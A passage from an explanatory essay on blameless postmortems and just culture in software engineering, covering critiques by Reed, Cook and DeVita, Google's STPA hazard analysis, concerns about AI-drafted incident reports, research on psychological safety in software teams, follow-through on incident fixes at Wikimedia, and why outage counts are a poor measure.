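Allspaw says engineers remain "on the hook" for making the company safer. They explain what they did, help to design the repair and teach their colleagues to avoid the same mistake. They are well placed to do this because nobody knows more about the error. But they also need the time and authority to make the repair. If a manager moves an engineer straight on to the next feature, she can explain what she did but has no time to help fix the problem.

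This works for an honest mistake, but it is less clear what to do about someone who is repeatedly careless. Suppose an engineer at the payroll company skips the same check before three releases, and all three break the service. A postmortem can show whether other people skip it too. If they do, perhaps because the check takes an hour and fails at random, he may just have been unlucky. But if everyone else does the check and his colleagues have already asked him twice to do it, his manager should deal with it separately as a performance problem. If the postmortem becomes a disciplinary hearing, other engineers will be careful what they say at the next one.

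A blameless postmortem assumes good intentions, so it does not cover deliberate harm. Just culture makes this exception explicit. DeVita (2023), in *Reckoning with the harm we do*, quotes an aviation manifesto that protects people whose actions fit their training and experience, but not those responsible for gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. An employee who destroys customer records out of spite is clearly not protected. An engineer who bypasses an approval step at three in the morning to restore a service has also wilfully broken a rule, but may be praised or condemned depending on whether it worked.

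The safety researcher Richard Cook objected to letting managers decide after the event which violations deserve a sanction. In a passage that DeVita reproduces, he called just culture "almost entirely a fig leaf for the usual management blame assignment". If he meant that no violation deserves a sanction, he went too far. But he was right to worry about who decides, especially when the manager judging the engineer also refused to fund a safer system.

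A more ordinary problem is that managers may read postmortems before performance reviews. Etsy's guide recommends opening the records to everyone in the company, and Google recommends rewarding good postmortems through performance management, so managers will read them. While deciding whom to reward for candour, they can also notice whose name keeps coming up. Google warns against stigmatising people who write many postmortems, but following that advice depends on managers' restraint. A company could adopt a rule that appraisals count the repairs someone made after an incident and ignore the incident itself, but engineers would believe it only after seeing a few people speak openly and get promoted.

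### Blame that nobody voices

Reed thinks the word "blameless" sets an unrealistic expectation. In TechBeacon's *Blameless postmortems don't work. Here's what does*, he argued that people are wired to blame and that telling them to stop only makes them hide it. He cited a talk in which the researcher Brené Brown described blame as a way to discharge pain and discomfort. A talk is weak evidence for a claim about human evolution, but his practical advice doesn't depend on that claim. He wants teams to be "blame-aware", meaning that they notice blame when it appears, allow for it and then return to the incident. This includes noticing when engineers blame themselves for mistyping a command, because self-blame can end an inquiry as quickly as blaming someone else.

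Reed described a company whose postmortems stayed hostile despite efforts to improve them. It turned out that a senior vice-president held a weekly meeting where his subordinates had to explain outages and "take responsibility". They competed to blame one another, using what their teams' postmortems had found.

PagerDuty, which sells incident-response software, has adopted Reed's position in a guide still called *The Blameless Postmortem*. Allspaw had made a similar concession in 2012, accepting that people would keep judging decisions by their outcomes and explaining behaviour by character. Allspaw and Reed disagree more about what to call the meeting than about what to do in it.

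Jessica DeVita's research suggests that the problem goes beyond the meeting. She asked people who deal with software incidents whether the work had harmed or traumatised them, and a majority described some harm. One said a chief technology officer had threatened to fire them for refusing to take the blame. Another had an anxiety attack at every alert. A third complained in a postmortem that nobody had listened during the outage, and the manager asked whether the engineer had been clear enough. That account shows how a meeting can avoid open accusations and still leave someone feeling accused. People with bad experiences may have been more willing to take part, so her results don't show how common such harm is across the industry.

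DeVita argues for a restorative just culture, in which the organisation asks who was harmed and how to repair the trust and relationships the incident damaged. She draws on Dekker's view that accountability can be forward-looking, with people telling their story so that others can learn from it. She also recommends confidential ways to report hazards, support from peers, and access to a psychologist. Investigators may need this help too, because they can lose sleep over events they had no part in.

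Such support helps even when nobody is blamed. One participant was still troubled long after an outage that had gone about as well as it could, and felt better only when the larger repairs were finished almost two years later. Being on call caused other harms. A participant thought that a humane rota needed at least six people, which depends more on funding than on how people write postmortems.

In Westrum's table, "justice" is the bureaucratic response to failure. Just culture fits that column when it is used mainly to sort actions into acceptable and unacceptable ones. DeVita's version is closer to inquiry, because participants start with several people's accounts and ask what needs to change. A company using it can still repair relationships but leave the technical fault in the software.

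### Looking for hazards before an outage

Even an honest and thorough postmortem can be written only after something has gone wrong. *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) includes a chapter on finding hazards in advance, which discusses major outages in which no component fails. It begins with a day in 2019 when people mostly could not find places in Japan on Google Maps, an outage for which Google's engineers later wrote a very good postmortem.

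Falzone and Sloss of Google explained the company's new approach, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in a 2024 article for USENIX. STPA comes from Nancy Leveson's work at MIT. Engineers map which parts of a system control which others, and what information each controller receives. For every control action, they ask what would happen if it were missing, wrong, badly timed, or too short or too long. They then look for situations that could lead to each problem.

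One example is a Google program that reduces a service's allowance of computing resources when the service seems to be using less than it has. The program can cut the allowance below what the service needs, even if its calculation is correct, because the figure it receives for current use may be too low. In 2021 it received such a figure for a critical service. The system waited several weeks before making the cut, as a precaution, but it sent no warning, and the cut caused a significant outage. Google had concentrated on the calculation and paid less attention to its inputs.

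Falzone and Sloss also criticise how Google's postmortems explain outages. They object to saying that a bug and weak rate limits "caused thousands of servers to go offline", which is almost exactly how the workbook introduces the disk-wiping case. Explaining an outage as a chain of causes encourages engineers to fix one cause and stop. The starting point is also arbitrary, since the chain could begin with the bug, the rate limits or the decision to automate the work. Google has therefore also adopted a companion method for investigating incidents after they happen.

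They report that STPA has found hundreds of potential problems at Google, with each analysis taking a few weeks of engineers' time. That figure doesn't measure how many outages were avoided. The method also depends on engineers being candid about which parts of their system they don't understand.

### When AI writes the review

AI tools now do some of the work of writing postmortems. In *AI in SRE*, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues describe tools at Google that rebuild an incident's timeline from chat messages, notes and typed commands. Other tools file the follow-up tasks, assign them to engineers and export the finished postmortem.

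In *I am dreading our LLM-written incident report future*, Hochstein (2026) accepts that AI can do much of the tedious work of gathering data, but he objects to having it write the explanation. On his blog, Surfing Complexity, he argues that people often discover they don't understand an incident only when they try to explain it in writing. If AI does the writing, nobody has to face those gaps, and a wrong explanation of an outage can stay on file for years. In a passage reproduced on the blog Elezea, he adds that AI-written reports are more dangerous than AI-written code, because engineers can at least test whether the code does what they want.

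This is an argument, not an experimental result, but it fits Reed's observations of engineers using incident reviews to correct their understanding of the system. Readers might still learn from an accurate report written by AI, but the people who would otherwise have written it would lose more, and they will often handle the next outage.

AI also has trouble reconstructing Allspaw's five things. Logs show what an engineer did and many of the effects, but they include expectations and assumptions only if someone typed them. Google's timeline tool can pick out a theory an engineer mentioned in chat, but not one she kept to herself for fear of looking stupid. AI can also give any postmortem a polite, blameless tone, which makes tone a less reliable sign of how people treated one another.

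The company incident.io, which sells tools for this work, similarly recommends in *What does using AI for post-mortems actually mean?* that teams automate the preparation but let people decide what to learn from the incident and which fixes matter, because someone has to be able to defend the conclusions. This would save much of the tedious work. But an engineer who was up all night with the outage may approve a finished draft in the morning without thinking it through.

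## Do safe teams and blameless postmortems lead to better software?

The best-known evidence that psychologically safe teams do better work comes from Project Aristotle, Google's study of its own teams. *Psychological Safety and Norm Clarity in Software Engineering Teams* (Lenberg and Feldt, 2018) summarises press accounts of the project. Google's researchers conducted more than 200 interviews and tested over 250 attributes on more than 180 teams. They concluded that five things mattered: psychological safety, dependability, structure and clarity, the meaning of the work, and its impact. They found that psychological safety was by far the most important and that the other four depended on it.

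Lenberg and Feldt think this publicity, much of it in 2016, partly explains why the term became popular with software practitioners. Many software teams practise agile development, working in short cycles and adjusting the plan after each one. Buvik and Tkalich (2021) write in *Psychological Safety in Agile Software Development Teams* that the coaches who advise these teams pay close attention to psychological safety and use various techniques to raise it.

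Google publicised its conclusions but never published the data or a full research paper, so outsiders can't tell how much better the safe teams did, or how firmly the data supported the ranking. This matters because even if none of the 250 attributes Google tested had anything to do with performance, about a dozen would have passed the usual 5 per cent test for statistical significance by chance. Psychological safety is unlikely to be one of these flukes, because other research also links it to performance. Buvik and Tkalich cite a 2017 review by Frazier and colleagues, which combined 136 samples covering nearly 5,000 groups in many kinds of work and found that safer groups performed their tasks better. But that review doesn't show that safety matters more than anything else in a software team.

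### Research on software teams

In *Psychological Safety in Software Engineering Teams*, Manzoor, Akbar and colleagues (2026) mapped 112 studies from 2006 to June 2026 and found mostly positive associations between psychological safety and the outcomes studied. Of these studies, 67 had evidence on productivity, 34 on satisfaction, 33 on innovation and 25 on software quality.

These totals are a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. Manzoor and colleagues accepted studies of psychological safety "and/or human factors", so some of the 112 may be mainly about leadership or trust. They also give the number of studies on ways to improve psychological safety as 44 in one place and 88 in another. Although they warn that the evidence shows only associations, their summaries say that psychological safety "improves" productivity and quality. *Accelerate* also makes it easy to mistake correlation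 for cause.

Manzoor and colleagues found that definitions and measures varied widely. Santana, Monte and colleagues (2025) found more agreement in *Psychological Safety in Software Workplaces*, a systematic review of 28 studies. Of these, 24 used Edmondson's definition and 15 used her questionnaire. Santana and colleagues probably found more agreement because they searched only for psychological safety, while Manzoor and colleagues, in their larger mapping, also searched for terms such as "social factors". However, three studies adapted the questionnaire's statements, for example to stress openness to technical suggestions rather than personal vulnerability.

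The studies' designs are a bigger problem than their definitions. Santana and colleagues found no study that collected data from different groups of people, as Edmondson did in 1999 when she asked outside managers to rate the furniture teams. Most relied on survey answers from a single group, so they are open to the same common-method bias as DORA's research. None followed teams over time. The later mapping covers four times as many studies, but few of those followed teams over time either.

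Only one of the 28 studies tried to make teams safer. In 2022 Christensen and Tell used activities that encouraged teams to discuss subjects they usually avoided, and members felt safer afterward. This suggests that a team's sense of safety can change, but it doesn't show whether the team's software would improve. Manzoor and colleagues found that researchers recommend practices such as coaching, clearer roles and supportive leadership far more often than they test them.

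### Clear norms, reflection and quality

Lenberg and Feldt surveyed 217 people from 38 teams at five Swedish companies about psychological safety, team performance and the clarity of their team's norms. Norms are clear when members know and agree on how they should behave, for example, whether they may commit unfinished code. Of the 217 people, 163 also answered questions about job satisfaction.

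Psychological safety and clear norms were both associated with better performance and greater satisfaction. Clear norms were the stronger predictor, with a standardised coefficient 30 per cent larger than safety's for performance and 71 per cent larger for satisfaction. A coefficient of 0.25 means that when one predictor is a standard deviation higher and the other stays the same, the outcome is a quarter of a standard deviation higher.

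| Outcome | Clear norms | Psychological safety | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team performance | 0.319 | 0.246 | 1.30 |
| Job satisfaction | 0.399 | 0.233 | 1.71 |

The study's margins of error are so wide that chance could explain both gaps. The analysis also treats respondents as independent, although teammates share a manager, a project and a recent history, so it overstates the precision of the estimates. The study is good evidence that clear norms deserve attention alongside safety, but weak evidence that they matter more. The two are also hard to separate in practice. A company that promises not to punish honest mistakes, and keeps its word, makes its teams safer and their norms clearer.

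All the outcomes were respondents' own judgments of whether their team produced good work and delivered on schedule and within budget. Company records could have been used to check schedule and budget. Lenberg and Feldt acknowledge that objective measures or managers' ratings would have made the findings more trustworthy.

Buvik and Tkalich tested whether people who feel safe discuss how their team works, change what isn't working, and perform better as a result. This is relevant to postmortems, which are a formal way for a team to reflect. In June 2020, the researchers surveyed 236 people in 43 Norwegian teams, asking them to describe normal working conditions rather than the lockdown. They averaged the answers within each team.

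Safer teams reflected more (coefficient 0.31) and rated their performance higher (0.42). But the link between reflection and performance was only 0.17 and was not statistically significant. The part of safety's effect that would pass through reflection is the product of 0.31 and 0.17, or about 0.05. These results don't support the explanation that safety improves performance through reflection, but they don't refute it, because a study of 43 teams can easily miss a modest effect. Reflection may also help only with some kinds of work. Buvik and Tkalich cite an earlier study of software teams in which reflection improved performance when the tasks were innovative and members depended heavily on one another for results.

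Members also scored these outcomes themselves, rating their own team's efficiency, quality and overall performance. Averaging the scores reduces the effect of one person's bad week, but not the effect of a good mood the whole team shares after a successful release.

Adam Alami and colleagues (2024) studied software quality, which is closer to what users notice. According to Santana and colleagues' summary, the work suggested that safety contributes to quality because people discuss problems openly and admit mistakes. Edmondson made a similar argument about nurses, and it makes sense in software, where a developer who admits to not understanding a piece of code may get help before releasing it. But this evidence also came from practitioners' own answers, so it shows what they believe about their software's quality. Users may have found defects that the practitioners didn't know about.

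DORA's link between culture and delivery is more convincing than any of these results, because many of its delivery questions were about facts.

### Do organisations keep what they learn?

Google also makes the boldest claim about postmortems. In its 2016 chapter on postmortem culture, it credits that culture with fewer outages but gives no figures. An honest discussion can reduce outages only if someone records the lesson, someone acts on it, and people still know about it when a similar problem arises.

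Even an organisation with strong reasons to learn from software failures can fail to record and share the lessons. In *Learning From Software Failures* (2025), Anandayuvaraj, Lund and colleagues interviewed ten engineers at a national space research centre, in a department that supports about 15 space missions. None described a formal process for drawing lessons from failures. Eight said that documenting lessons was informal and left to the individual, and half said it didn't happen. The department had a wiki for lessons learned, but it held entries from few projects, and most of the engineers hardly knew about it.

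The department instead had one very experienced engineer, whom colleagues consulted when they got stuck. This engineer described questionnaires meant to help teams reflect on failures and apply the lessons to new designs, but admitted that people didn't use them and that "failures are made again and again". Nobody else mentioned the questionnaires. All ten interviewees had seen the same kinds of problem recur.

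Many of the engineers discussed failures over coffee, in stand-up meetings or by knocking on a colleague's door. At least part of the problem was therefore forgetting, rather than fear of speaking up. A team can discuss a fault candidly and still lose the lesson when the person who fixed it changes jobs. One engineer recalled a problem that came back five months after the team had discussed it.

Five more interviews, at organisations in fields such as defence, healthcare and car manufacturing, gave similar results. One interviewee said people put follow-up actions in a wiki or an email, but didn't know whether anybody checked that they got done. The study is small, and two of the ten engineers at the space centre are co-authors, though they took no part in analysing the interviews. It has no comparison group, so it can't show that a formal process would have prevented the repeated failures.

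Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, does have a formal process, and it publishes its incident reports along with many of the tasks and code changes that follow. Pope and Sillito (2026) used these records to trace what happened after 477 incidents. Their earlier work examined the changes that organisations propose after an incident, but not whether the organisations make them.

The reports, from 2015 to 2024, contained 1,362 proposed actions. About 30 per cent had no link to a task or a code change. Engineers may have carried some of them out anyway, but the records don't show it. Google advises giving every fix a tracking number to prevent this.

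When engineers did create a task, they usually finished it. By spring 2025 they had completed 72.6 per cent of the tasks that came from incidents, compared with 61.6 per cent of a random sample of other tasks. The gap is largely due to engineers closing more of the other tasks as duplicates or invalid, so it is weaker evidence of commitment to reliability than it seems. The share still open was similar, at 16.5 per cent of incident tasks and 18.4 per cent of the others.

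The incident tasks took a median of 68 days, compared with 29 for other tasks, and a quarter of those that engineers closed had been open for more than 447 days. They took longer even though engineers initially marked almost a third of them as high priority or as an emergency, compared with 12 per cent of other tasks. The few emergencies took a median of only 12 hours, but overall there was no correlation between a task's priority and how long it stayed open.

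Pope and Sillito read the discussions of 33 tasks, most of them unusually slow for their priority, to find out why. Sometimes engineers had completed the urgent part and left the rest, or needed to investigate further before they knew what to change. Other tasks competed with new work, and several were forgotten. More than half of the code changes that followed incidents were to server configuration, where the median change was only six lines. Working out what to change may often take longer than making the change, so a long delay isn't necessarily a sign of neglect. But a fault left in place for 15 months could cause another outage before it is fixed.

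Wikimedia has a better record of follow-through than the space centre, as one would expect if a formal process helps. But the two organisations also differ in many other ways, including the software they write and how publicly they work. Pope and Sillito also followed each change only until it entered the shared code, so they could not establish whether it reached the running service or prevented an outage.

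### Does the absence of blame make the difference?

Both studies are about learning from failure in general. Neither compares teams that blame individuals with teams that don't, so they can't show how much blamelessness contributes.

The case for blamelessness rests on a chain of separate findings. Edmondson's hospital study suggests that people who fear punishment report fewer mistakes. In software, Santana and colleagues cite a 2023 interview and survey study by Alami and colleagues that identified the absence of blame as one of the foundations of psychological safety. Manzoor and colleagues list seven studies in which hierarchy or a culture of blame discouraged people from speaking up. Other surveys link psychological safety to self-rated performance. Each step is plausible, but no study follows the whole chain from a change in how a company treats mistakes to a change in how often its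 service fails.

The effect of blamelessness is also hard to isolate because companies seldom introduce it alone. Suppose the payroll company stops naming engineers in its postmortems and, in the same month, gives every fix an owner and a deadline. If outages fall over the following year, the engineers may have become more candid, or they may have been no more candid than before but completed more of the fixes. Google's procedure combines blamelessness with agreed triggers, expert review and tracked fixes, so even with good figures on Google's outages, it would be unclear which part helped.

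Even without this evidence, companies have a good reason to avoid blame, since they can only fix what people disclose. But the space centre and Wikimedia cases both suggest that a company whose engineers already speak openly may gain more from tracking its fixes than from further efforts to remove blame.

### Why outage counts are a poor test

It is hard to tell whether blameless postmortems work by counting a company's outages before and after it adopts them, partly because severe outages are rare. If a service averages four a year and nothing about it changes, chance alone will produce two or fewer in about one year out of four. A company that introduced postmortems just before such a year could mistakenly credit them with halving its outages.

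Outage counts also depend on changes to the service. A company might have 10 outages in a year with 1,000 releases and 12 in the next year with 2,000. Outages have risen by a fifth, but outages per release have fallen by 40 per cent. Users care about the total, though the rate may be more useful for judging the engineers' methods. New customers, new features and a move to different data centres can also change the number of failures, regardless of how the company handles blame.

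The most awkward difficulty is that a successful policy can make the figures look worse. Suppose a company's services fail 100 times in a year, counting small failures that one engineer could quietly repair, and staff report 40 per cent of them. The company then stops punishing people for mistakes. The next year there are fewer failures, and staff report more of them:

| | Before | After | Change |
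|---|---|---|---|
| True failures | 100 | 80 | Down 20% |
| Share reported | 40% | 70% | Up 30 percentage points |
| Reported failures | 40 | 56 | Up 40% |

A manager who sees only the last row will think the policy has failed. With 80 true failures, reports would have fallen only if staff had reported fewer than half of them. Conversely, if a harsh new manager frightened staff into reporting only 20 per cent of failures, and the true number rose to 120, the company would record 24 and appear to have improved greatly.

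Counts of incident reports can be hard to interpret. Pope and Sillito's data include 124 Wikimedia reports from 2015 and 2016 but only 55 from 2023 and 2024. The sites may have become much more reliable, or engineers may have become less inclined to write reports.

Counting only outages that users notice would reduce this problem, because nobody can hide that a website is down. But these outages are the rarest failures, so their count depends most on luck. Small failures are common enough to reveal a trend, but a company learns about many of them only if its engineers are willing to report them.
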